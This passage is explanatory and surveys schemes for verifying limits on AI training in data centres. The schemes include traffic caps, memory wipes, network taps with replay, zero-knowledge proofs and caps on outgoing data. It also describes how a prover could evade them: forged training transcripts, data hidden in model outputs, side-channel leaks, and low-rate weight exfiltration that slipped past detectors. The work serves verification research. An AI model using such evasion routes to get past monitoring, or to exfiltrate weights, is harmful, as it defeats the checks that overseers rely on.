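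The verifier could also try to make training impractically slow, which would not require detecting it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text for inference but not the updates for training. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limits, but would not need to see any code.

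Suppose each rack may send 10 megabytes per second (MB/s), and a model has a trillion parameters, as its weights are also called. At one byte per parameter, a full update is 10^12 bytes, so sending it takes:

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

An informal analysis, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, estimates that a run near the frontier needs at least thousands of sequential updates. A thousand updates at 28 hours each would take more than three years. The limit would barely affect text inference. From Google's reported traffic in late 2025, the analysis estimates that a rack with the power of 100 H100s receives about 20 kilobytes of text per second, a five-hundredth of the limit. It therefore suggests a much lower cap of 100 kilobytes per second (KB/s), at which one full update would take 116 days. Services that send or receive video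 would need a far higher cap, which would slow training less.

The calculation assumes that the racks exchange a full update at every step. Some training methods communicate much less, which weakens the limit. One such method is SparseLoCo. In 2025 its developers used it to train a model with 2 billion parameters across 16 groups of chips, and matched the results of ordinary training. The largest run with the method so far used 20 groups to train Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters. The groups exchanged roughly 4,400 times less data than they would have by sharing full updates, at four bytes per parameter, after every step.

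A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at four bytes each, would take 111 hours to send at 10 MB/s. The reduction achieved with Covenant-72B would bring the average down to about a minute and a half per step. If the computing for each step takes ten seconds, the limit would then slow training roughly tenfold, instead of by a factor of tens of thousands. The method may not work as well at that size, because Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model and its training used 20 groups, while the example has 3,125 racks. Nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison, so the loss in quality is unknown.

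### Wiping the memory

Training updates a state that must be kept from one step to the next. For a trillion-parameter model, the weights and the optimiser's working values take up roughly 10 terabytes or more. If the prover periodically erases everything in a rack and reloads only an approved model, an inference service can resume after a pause, but a training run loses any progress it has not saved elsewhere. Wipes therefore work best combined with a traffic limit. If sending an update takes 28 hours under that limit, a rack wiped once a day can never finish sending one.

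The verifier needs proof that the memory is empty. Amodo Design, the engineering firm that provided the H200 for both chip-level current studies, describes its attempt to get this proof in *Memory Wipes*, a note by samdorey. The verifier sends the prover's machine a short random number. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of values and overwrites its whole memory with them. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. Each value depends on so many earlier ones that the machine could not recalculate a missing value in time.

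The processor in the test could perform 40.9 million of these calculations a second, or about 40,900 in a millisecond. Amodo therefore used only values that take at least 65,536 calculations to reproduce. To obtain enough of them, the machine has to calculate far more values than it stores. An early version calculated about 2,084 values for each one it stored and would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes (GiB). Splitting the memory into sections and filling them in parallel made the process much faster.

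Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and scaled them up to Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Disks were the main obstacle. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s slowed down after 12 GiB and took about 1 hour 35 minutes to fill. At that speed, filling the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. A whole rack would take about as long, because the operator would have to wipe all its servers together.

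Amodo estimates that wiping one GB200 server without its disks would take 43 minutes. One such wipe a day would take up 3% of the server's time, and a 24-hour wipe once a week would take up 14%. Both durations are estimates because Amodo has not yet timed a wipe of a whole rack.

Some memory would also remain unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to run the wipe. Amodo hopes to reduce this to less than 1 GiB. Drives are a bigger problem because they contain reserve space that the computer cannot normally address, which may add up to more than 100 TB in a full rack. Keeping the drives outside the racks would make wipes faster and more complete, and Amodo plans to study data centre layouts that would allow this.

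### Training that consists mostly of inference

All these methods rely on training and inference being different activities. Reinforcement learning, now an important part of developing advanced models, combines them. The model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and a separate procedure scores its answers. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it can use most of the compute.

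While chips are producing answers, they run no backward pass or optimiser update that a probe could detect. They also exchange little data, so a traffic limit hardly slows them. A classifier could correctly label their work as inference even though the developer is using the answers to train a model.

The agreement would therefore have to define which computing counts. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 10^26 FLOP in total, 80% of it to produce answers. If the limit covers only the computing that changes weights, the run counts as 2×10^25 FLOP and is well within it. The run reaches the limit if everything that contributes to the new model counts. In that case, the verifier would have to know what happened to the answers, which it cannot learn from power or traffic volume because the same generated program might go to a paying customer or into the next round of training.

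### How well the methods would have to work

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* takes reinforcement learning into account and concludes that the prototypes available when it was written would hardly slow training at all. It estimates that any one of the following would probably be enough to slow training with current algorithms:

- The verifier can account for more than 95% of the declared chips' computing or memory, by estimating what the declared work should have needed and comparing this with the machines' capacity.
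- The prover wipes each rack's memory every few minutes.
- By repeating a sample of the computation, the verifier limits the share of output that could carry unexplained data to less than 0.01%.

The 95% figure is based on the assumption that a state might have about 5% of its computing power at undeclared sites, so a more exact account of the declared chips would add little. Kimpson and colleagues' best result for power measurement leaves 5.9% unexplained, narrowly missing the 95% figure. Amodo's 43-minute wipe takes longer than the proposed interval between wipes. For repeated computation, existing prototypes leave about 1% unexplained according to the analysis, which is a hundred times too much.

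These thresholds are rough because they come from about a week's work. According to the analysis, developers would probably need at least a year to find training methods that worked under such restrictions, if they could find any. It gives no estimate for a period when AI systems are speeding up the research. A later addition gives a more optimistic view of verification, in which accounting for memory and repeating outputs are probably workable at short notice.

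### Keeping chips switched off

The verifier doesn't need to tell training from inference if it requires the prover to switch chips off. A chip without power can do neither, so this also covers reinforcement learning. Power readings also become much easier to interpret, because the verifier doesn't have to estimate the energy use of declared work. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so 20,000 of them draw 14 megawatts. If 1% of those chips were running at a site that was supposed to be off, they would add about 140 kilowatts. That could be lost in the normal fluctuations of a busy data centre, but it would stand out against an almost constant reading near zero.

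Switching off chips slows training in proportion, so a run at the limit of 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as long with 90,000 of the 100,000 chips off. The remaining 10,000 could keep serving customers, and inspectors could concentrate their instruments on them. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, though, those 10,000 chips would need less than three days to reach the limit, so nearly all the chips would have to be off to gain much time.

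Besides idle chips and lost services, the drawback is that the state keeps the chips and could switch them back on if it left the agreement.

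## Can records and repeated computation confirm what was run?

A power meter may show that a cluster is training a model, but not whether the run took 6×10^25 FLOP, as its owner declared, or three times as much. To check that, the verifier needs a record of the work and a way to test whether the record is true. The usual proposal is to repeat the computation, because a second machine with the same program and inputs should produce the same output. Repeating everything would take a second set of data centres, so the verifier repeats only a small random part.

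### Snapshots of a model in training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how this could apply to training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware copies its piece to storage at random moments, about once every ten days, and keeps a fingerprint of the copy. The timing is random so that the prover cannot load harmless weights just before a copy is made. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.

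For each fingerprint, the prover must supply a *training transcript*, which consists of the run's settings, its training data in order and complete copies of the model saved along the way. The final weights depend on all of these, so an invented transcript should lead to different weights. To test a transcript, the verifier loads a saved copy, trains it on the listed data up to the point where the next copy was saved, and compares the result with that copy. It does this for only a few stretches of the run. The prover would not want to hand over its data and models, so the test would take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

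A large run leaves snapshots on many chips, so inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to examine for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, if the prover owns 100,000 H100s:

| Size of the training run | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 3.14×10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 |
| 2.56×10^24 FLOP (PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 |
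| 9.9×10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.27×10^26 FLOP | 60 |

By the same formula, applying the running example's limit of 10^26 FLOP as the threshold would take about 75 inspections a year. But a snapshot from the first 10^26 FLOP of a run doesn't prove that the run went any further, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. To catch runs that barely reach the limit, inspectors would have to set the threshold at half the limit and examine about 150 chips. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would need to examine about 15,000.

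Shavit also estimated that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has.

The inspections look manageable, but the transcripts are a harder problem. Shavit borrowed the idea of transcripts from *proof of learning*, a method for showing who trained a model, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. A state that has broken an agreement is better placed to cheat than the forgers in that research, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than it used on the run. Shavit suggests that provers commit to the settings and data before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights a snapshot will record. This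 doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. The scheme also needs chips with trustworthy firmware, and it would have to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, until someone finds a reliable way to tell that work from training.

### A recorder on the cable

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes putting the recorder on the network cable instead of the chip, so that engineers could fit it to existing data centres. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover and verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world.

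Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot at one of the five declared sites. The chips that answer it belong to a group of a few hundred, and the group's only connection to the outside world passes through a *network tap*, a device that copies data on its way past. The question and its answer then go through these steps:

1. The tap cuts the passing data into blocks and calculates a fingerprint of each. It does not interpret the data and cannot tell where one message ends and the next begins.
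2. The tap sends the fingerprints to the verifier, as commitments. An optical splitter gives the prover the same stream, so the prover can recalculate the fingerprints from its own copy of the data and make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims the blocks contain. One entry might read that certain blocks hold the answer to a certain request.
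4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some blocks at random. The prover must produce data that match their fingerprints.
5. Computers in a closed environment inside the data centre run the request again on the declared model and compare the answer with the recorded one. They also check whether the work was inference and whether the model was an approved one.
6. If the computers agree, they release a very short result to both sides.

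A prover who cannot produce matching data fails the check outright. If the data match but the replay gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the computers in the closed environment produce different results from one another, the two sides also investigate, and no result leaves that environment.

The two states never have to agree on a trustworthy chip, which Cankaya considers almost impossible. He points out that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. His design lets each side rely on its own machines:

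| Equipment | Who relies on it | How the others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | The prover | The verifier believes only what it can check against the recorded traffic |
| Network tap | The verifier | The prover sees everything the tap sends and recalculates it |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both sides | The parts contain no logic circuits, so both sides can inspect them |
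| Small control computers for replay | The prover, the verifier and a third party, each with its own | No result leaves unless all of them agree |
| Fast chips that do the replaying | Nobody | They receive the inputs but not the answer they are supposed to reproduce |

The last row allows ordinary AI chips to do the heavy computation. A compromised chip could repeat the recorded answer if it knew it, so the answer has to be hidden from the chip to ensure that it can pass only by doing the computation.

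All of this depends on the tap capturing all traffic. A prover might send data around it by radio or along the power lines, so the verifier would install sensors, filters and jammers. Cankaya thinks holding such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, an update of 10^12 bytes would take about 250 years to send, so small leaks would not help much with training.

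Training is harder to record than inference, because a tap around a few hundred chips would have to keep up with all the updates they exchange with the rest of the cluster. The verifier could draw the boundary around the whole training cluster instead, or record random samples of the internal traffic.

### How many false computations get through?

The sampling formula for the chip inventory also works for computations. If the verifier replays one in 1,000 computations, a prover who falsifies *k* of them escapes detection with probability 0.999^*k*. That probability is about 50% for 690 false computations and about 5% for 3,000. On average, about 1,000 false computations go undetected before the verifier catches one.

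Whether that matters depends on the size of each computation. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each *token*, the short piece of text that language models process. A request with 10,000 tokens to a model with a trillion weights therefore takes about 2×10^16 FLOP, and 1,000 false requests of that size add up to 2×10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 10^26 limit. But if the prover may declare a single "computation" of 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 false ones add up to 10^27 FLOP, ten times the limit. The verifier therefore has to cap the size of each computation as well as sample the computations.

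Limits on the size of computations can also separate inference from training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), by Reuter and colleagues, bases a test on such limits. A data centre's work is *compartmentalized* if the prover can divide it into separate computations that each stay below set limits on input size, output size and amount of computing. The paper argues that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it.

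If the weights and software of an approved model are fixed in advance, a very long request of a million tokens needs only about 2 megabytes of input, at two bytes per token. A prover could try to pass off a whole training run as one computation, but a trillion tokens of training text take up about 2 terabytes, a million times as much. It could instead disguise each training step as a separate request, but each step needs the weights and optimiser values from the previous one. For a model with a trillion parameters, these take up 10 terabytes or more, about five million times as much as the long request. Compression would have to be extreme to close the gap.

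With this method, the verifier doesn't have to judge from the prover's code whether it is training, which would be difficult if the prover had written the code to mislead. The method only partly covers reinforcement learning, because the declared chips could produce answers, which would pass the test, and a small hidden cluster could use those answers to change the weights. The prover would then have to bring the new weights back to the declared chips, where they would count as a new model that needs approval.

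### Getting the same result twice

Replay works only if repeating an honestly reported computation gives the same result, and on AI chips it often doesn't. The chips round every intermediate result, so the order of additions can change the answer. In a format with seven digits of precision, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 comes to 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 comes to 1. A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many customers' requests it is handling at once. In training, these differences accumulate, and two runs that start out identical gradually diverge.

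The verifier could accept results that are close enough, as Shavit's scheme does, but every difference it tolerates gives the prover room to hide data in its outputs or pass off one computation as another. This is why *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a strict target of 0.01% for unexplained output.

Developers can remove the differences by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order. The loss of performance seems modest. DeepSeek, which does this in its own training, reports a minimal loss, and the American company Thinking Machines reports about 5%. For 100,000 chips, a 5% loss would be like leaving 5,000 of them idle.

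Cankaya thinks provers can avoid even that. They would record the type of chip, the exact weights, how they divided the model between chips, the software versions and the number of requests handled together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, a different kind of processor can reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but his program is slow. Network traffic is also difficult to reproduce, because ordinary software splits the same message into packets differently each time. The prover must either store the original traffic or use special networking software that always splits a message the same way.

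Even if innocent mismatches were very rare, inspectors would have some to investigate every day. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 chips serves 17 billion requests a day, so 100,000 chips would serve about 8.5 billion. If the verifier replayed one request in 1,000 and one replay in a million failed for an innocent reason, such as a memory error, there would be eight or nine false alarms a day. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

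### Proofs in place of replay

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a piece of data that lets the verifier confirm that a certain computation gave a certain output, without revealing the private numbers that went into it, such as the model's weights. The verifier might then not need a replay room, because its machines would never handle the prover's data. Most current systems still require the prover to publish the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers.

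Producing these proofs takes a great deal of computation. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a model with 81 million parameters. A later one, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one forward pass of a Llama model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. The same chip could run that pass in about 0.4 seconds at 40% utilisation, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. In informal tests on very small models, proofs of the chip's exact rounding took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

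Many researchers think overheads like these make zero-knowledge proofs impractical for now. Cankaya disagrees, because the prover has to prove only the computations the verifier picks. In his example, 100 of the company's 200,000 chips spend the whole day on proofs at zkLLM's speed and produce about 11,000. If every proof is correct, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. If false requests were no larger than honest ones, this would be precise enough even for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which requires unexplained computing to stay below about 0.08% of capacity. The example uses a small model. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya extrapolates that each proof would need ten times as much computation, so the same number of proofs would take 1,000 chips.

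Sampling could make proofs practical even if proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it. If the verifier asked for a proof of one token in a billion, the proofs would use about 0.1% of the data centre's computing. Sceptics object that each token depends on all the text before it, so a proof for one token might have to cover 10,000 earlier ones and take thousands of times more computing. One reply is that the prover could commit to the intermediate results for the earlier tokens as it produces them, and then prove only the last step.

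The reply has a drawback, because a prover could then use a false step to smuggle out false intermediate results as well as a false token. For a large model, these might come to about 30 kilobytes per step. A prover who expects to falsify a billion steps before being caught could send about 30 terabytes this way. That is enough for only about seven full updates of a trillion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter, but more updates would fit if they were compressed. Errors in translating a program into a form suitable for proof are also a concern, since they have let people prove false statements in other uses of the technique.

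Faster methods may change these figures. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes. They rely on the observation that two models with clearly different outputs must also differ in their intermediate results. The paper covers only inference from a correctly trained model. It also describes a way to settle a dispute between two servers when at least one of them is honest. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so a referee can find the disagreement quickly even in a large model. A replay room with rival computers could use a similar method when the computers disagree.

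### What engineers have built

By late 2026 many of the parts existed separately, but the complete system was still a design. Network taps are ordinary commercial products. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. But nobody built those devices to resist a hostile state, and Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that calculates fingerprints in simple, fixed circuits at the speeds a data centre needs. Researchers at Rice University have used a programmable network switch to remove hidden signals from traffic. A version in fixed circuits would be harder to hack, but it does not exist yet.

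*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, contains the most detailed design for a tap that two rivals could share. In it, processors from both sides check each other's fingerprints. Engineers still have to build it and test it against attacks. Amodo Design, the firm that tested memory wipes, is comparing types of tap and studying whether optical splitters work at the speeds of links between AI chips.

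There is less visible progress on recording training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) found no published design that fingerprints or commits to tensors (the arrays of numbers that AI chips exchange) as they travel through the network. It suggests that proofs of inference could require less computation, because the weights stay the same between requests.

The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) page reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on this kind of evidence in May, organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. But Cankaya's exact replay used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and zkLLM's proofs used a 13-billion-parameter model on a single chip. Frontier models are many times larger, and the example has 100,000 chips.

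### An unbroken record of use

If the taps run without interruption, their commitments can establish continuity of use, which seals and cameras cannot. Each commitment can include the fingerprint of the one before it, so removing or replacing one would invalidate all the later ones. The verifier then holds a continuous series from the day of installation, and the prover has to account for every part of it in the manifest. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a prover who cheats today would have to pass tests that have not yet been written.

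The prover is responsible for keeping the data, which could require a lot of storage. At the earlier estimate of 20 kilobytes of text per second for every 100 H100s, the five sites receive about 1.7 terabytes a day. Cankaya's cost estimate allows for total traffic of up to 100 times the text that customers send and receive. At 100 times the received text alone, the prover would store 170 terabytes a day, or about 15,000 terabytes over 90 days.

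A verifier could explain all the traffic and still miss some of the computing, because chips could train for days without sending anything out. The new weights would eventually have to leave, and Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could encode them in output that looks harmless. Replay should expose this if the verifier samples enough of the output, because the declared model would not reproduce the altered output. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an additional check called *compute accounting*, in which the prover shows that none of its jobs belonged to a forbidden run and that together they used the data centre's full capacity.

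Accounting for all of a site's computing capacity is difficult in practice. When a chip generates text for customers, its arithmetic circuits are often idle until data arrives from memory, so even an honest site's jobs will fall well short of full capacity. The verifier could require dummy calculations to fill the idle time, but these would use extra electricity and probably slow the service.

The consequences of missing data depend on who lost it. If the tap worked but the prover no longer has the data, the verifier still holds the fingerprints, and the prover cannot invent records that match them. If the prover has deleted 1% of its records to hide something, about 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the gap, as with missing chips.

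If the tap itself stopped, no fingerprints exist for that period, and the prover could invent any history for it. The verifier therefore has to add that period to its running total of unobserved computing. If the taps at all five sites stop for an hour, the prover could perform about 1.4×10^23 FLOP unobserved, which is negligible under a limit of 10^26 FLOP but 14% of a limit of 10^24.

If the tap stops, a half-trained model could still be in the machines' memory when it restarts. The prover would therefore have to wipe the memory and reload an approved model before the verifier could treat later commitments as a new starting point for a reliable record.

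## Which information stays closed to the verifier?

Replaying a customer's request requires the request itself, the model's weights and the code that runs them. A prover would want to keep all three from a rival. Baker and colleagues use *confidentiality* to mean protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access and above all from theft. They warn that verification without enough restraint could itself expose this information. The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website add military secrets and sensitive user data to the list.

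### What a prover would hold back

| Information | Why the prover withholds it | Question the verifier then can't answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who copies them has the finished model | Is the model in use the declared one, or the product of a secret run? |
| Training code and methods | A rival could train an equally good model with less compute | Did the run take the declared number of operations? |
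| Training datasets | They are expensive to assemble and may include private or classified material | Does the declared run really lead to the declared model? |
| Customers' prompts | Customers expect privacy, and prompts can reveal their business plans | Were chips reported as serving customers really doing so? |
| Military workloads | They show what the armed forces can do and what they are working on | Did chips reserved for defence carry out a forbidden run? |
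| Details of site security | They would help a thief, a saboteur or an enemy air force | Could chips leave the building without anyone noticing? |

Military workloads are probably the hardest to deal with, because a government may refuse to say even what kind of work the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that some agreements will have to cover those uses anyway. They consider the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for such agreements.

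### Why access can make an agreement impossible

An agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but the same monitoring may show the other side where to strike or how weak a state's forces are. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces this conflict through the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, the military rivalry of the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War. In the paper's basic model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches it, and a deal has to meet one requirement for each state.

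The first is transparency. In each period, the watched state can spend an amount *k* on secret arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the value the two states save by keeping the deal, which the watcher can use to reward compliance, and let *G* be what the cheat gains by becoming armed instead of being punished. Leaving out the small discount for having to wait a period, the watched state complies if:

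[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The watcher must detect a larger share of failed attempts when the state can cheat faster. With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the watcher must be able to detect at least 33% of failed attempts if secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and about 88% if the chance is 20%.

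The second requirement, security, puts an upper limit on τ. Above some level of access, the watcher learns so much that it would do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is below this limit. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

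Their historical cases fit this reasoning. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful limits of that period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The three sets of cases in the study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is common, though it may not have decided every failed negotiation. Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible. States that expect to be deceived may then accept intensive verification as a calculated risk.

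The conflict is worst when the limited activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets share the same building. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which is done in a few large plants, with a ban on making it into weapons, which could be done at any of many military bases. Counting AI chips is more like checking the production ban, because the chips fill large buildings and an inspector who reads serial numbers learns little else. Checking what the chips compute is more like checking the weapons ban, because a forbidden training run can use the same machines as a bank's chatbot and an intelligence agency's analysis.

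Vaynman and Volpe study this mixture of civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Daley uses their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology, where a single fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI clusters between the two because they are easy to see from outside, but the computers inside have many uses.

A verifier can do little to reduce the temptation to cheat, but it may be able to check compliance while learning little else. Arms controllers have tried two ways of doing this.

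### Covering things up, within rules

Under *managed access*, the inspected state may restrict what inspectors see but must help them answer their question in some other way. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out the rules for challenge inspections, which the OPCW carries out, in its verification annex. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off its computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals listed in the treaty are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only some members of the team to part of a site.

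In return, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. It must try to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, and prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a state cannot provide access to a place, it must try to meet the agency's requirements without delay at a neighbouring location or in some other way.

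Much of this would work for an inventory of chips. Operators could switch off screens, cover network diagrams and leave only the serial numbers visible. They could keep the guards' rota and the alarm system secret, provided inspectors could still check every exit large enough for a chip. But while an inspector who lifts a cover can tell a chemical shell from a filing cabinet, they can't tell by looking whether a rack is training a model or answering questions. To show how chips are being used, the prover would have to offer evidence about the computation instead.

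### Reporting only a yes or a no

Nuclear warheads are an extreme case of this problem, because the object inspectors must identify is itself secret. A detector beside a closed container can measure the radiation from the plutonium inside, but the full reading would reveal facts about the warhead's design. Researchers therefore developed the *information barrier*, sealed electronics placed between the detector and the inspector. It compares the reading with criteria both sides agreed on, shows a green or red light, and does not store the reading.

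The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. The equipment was designed to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors could test the equipment beforehand on samples whose contents were not secret.

The weakness is the electronics. The warhead's owner worries that they will leak the reading, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged them to show a green light. The two sides can build several identical devices, use one and let the inspectors take away another, chosen at random, to examine. But the problem remains unsolved for all but very simple circuits.

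### An evaluation room in the data centre

The working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to replay, in which computers from both sides and a third party repeat the work in a closed environment. That environment could be a room with only three server racks.

Each route by which information could leave the room has its own check. The verifier's requests come in over a link that physically carries signals in only one direction, and the prover watches it for anything travelling the other way. A result leaves only if all the computers agree on it, and the prover sees an exact copy. The prover's equipment then retransmits the result, because the verifier's machine could otherwise hide data in the timing or shape of the signal. The network taps elsewhere in the building leave timestamps out of their messages because the last digits could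 also hide data and nobody could check them.

People and objects are simpler to control. The prover's guards could search everyone who leaves, and would have to keep any computer or drive that had held the prover's data. The verifier therefore could not take its own machines home to check whether the prover had tampered with them, but it could take home a randomly chosen spare, as with the warhead equipment.

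The room also has to do much more than a warhead detector, which runs the same few checks on every container. Its computers must run large models and new screening software as the rules change, which gives an attacker more opportunities. The draft describes a small control computer that can check whether both sides have signed a program before running it. The prover could then refuse to sign a program that checked more than compliance, but a prover with something to hide could also refuse a fair one.

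A verifier could also misuse the alarm. If its computer deliberately gives a wrong answer, the other computers disagree and no result is released, but the verifier learns one bit (a single yes or no) from the missing result. The draft therefore recommends that the two sides agree on a limit for such faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

### Capping the outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works even if the prover has overlooked a weakness in the computers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. The time a secret takes to leave is:

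time = size in bits / bits allowed per second

A 10-kilobyte description of a training method is 80,000 bits, so at 1 kilobit per second it takes 80 seconds. At the same rate, other secrets of plausible sizes would take very different times:

| Secret | Assumed size | Time to leave at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Training text of a trillion tokens | 2 terabytes | about 500 years |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | about 250 years |
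| Training code | 100 megabytes | about 9 days |
| Description of a training method | 10 kilobytes | 80 seconds |
| One customer's prompt | 1 kilobyte | 8 seconds |
| Whether the site does a certain kind of military work | 1 bit | a thousandth of a second |

The cap protects weights and datasets very well but barely protects ideas. A good description of a training method might be worth more to a rival than the weights, because the rival could use it to improve every later model.

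MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that operators could limit hidden signals from AI servers to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the servers' cost. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has yet built and attacked a prototype. It concerns a prover smuggling data past the taps, not a verifier stealing secrets. The system overview sets a much stricter standard for the evaluation room, where even a few leaked bits could matter, and guards can protect three racks far more thoroughly than a whole data centre.

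Protecting a 10-kilobyte description for a year would require limiting the room's output to about 220 bits a day, which is possible if it reports infrequently enough. In the earlier example, the verifier replays one in 1,000 of 8.5 billion daily requests. Reporting a separate yes or no for each replay would release 8.5 million bits a day, enough to leak the description in about 14 minutes if an attacker controlled every answer. With a single combined yes or no each day, leaking the description would take 80,000 days, or about 219 years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly suggests protecting a company's models from thieves by blocking everything that leaves the checking server except its decision.

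The main data centre cannot limit its outgoing data as tightly, because it has to answer customers. Someone who controls the servers could hide data in small variations in those answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token if the verifier's replay tolerates ordinary rounding differences. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak about 40 megabits per second, or a terabyte in under three days. Requiring the replay to match exactly would remove most of that capacity.

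Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower cap, since ordinary language compresses much better than weights do. Statistical tests of the answers also help, but *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some attacks sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. The paper concludes that limiting attackers to such rates may slow the theft of a whole model enough to protect it, but cannot protect small secrets.

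### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse with AI. He considers a US-Chinese agreement that requires each side to declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. A government that fears espionage limits the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. With better analysis, the rival can regain some certainty, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, which makes the government even more cautious. Politicians who dislike the agreement cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more access.

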